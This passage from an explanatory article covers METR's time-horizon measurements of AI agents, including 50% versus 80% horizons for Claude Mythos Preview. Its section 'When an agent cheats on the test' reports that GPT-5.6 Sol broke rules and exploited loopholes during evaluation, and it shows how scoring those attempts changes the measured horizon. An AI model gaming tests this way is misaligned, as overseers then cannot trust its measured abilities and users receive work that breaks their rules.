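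METR's time horizons use this third measure. A 50% horizon of 11 hours does not mean that an agent ran for 11 hours, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

In its May 2026 results, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but an 80% horizon of only about 3 hours. If the failure rate had been constant throughout each task, the 80% horizon would have been at least 5 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few long tasks, so the 50% estimate shows that the model had reached the limit of the test. The 80% horizon is more useful to somebody who can't accept failure half the time.

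Neither figure applies directly to a team of agents. METR tests a model in a fairly simple scaffold, while Sumner's agents had reviewers, an engineer and repeated attempts at every failing test. This support is how a project of 6,000 human hours could succeed with a model from the same class as Mythos.

### When an agent cheats on the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold, a basic loop of reasoning and tool use. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under that rule, the model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

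METR also calculated an estimate without those attempts, which R&D World reports as 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

The way METR scores cheating can greatly change the measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of 16 hours each, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 67% if METR leaves out those attempts, and 80% if METR counts them as successes. Under the first rule, the 50% horizon is shorter than 16 hours. Under the other two, it is longer than the longest tasks in the suite, so METR has to extend the curve into a range where it has almost no data.

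The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, is the most relevant to the billing company, which would not accept a port that broke the database rule. But it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks within the rules if it had not found a loophole.
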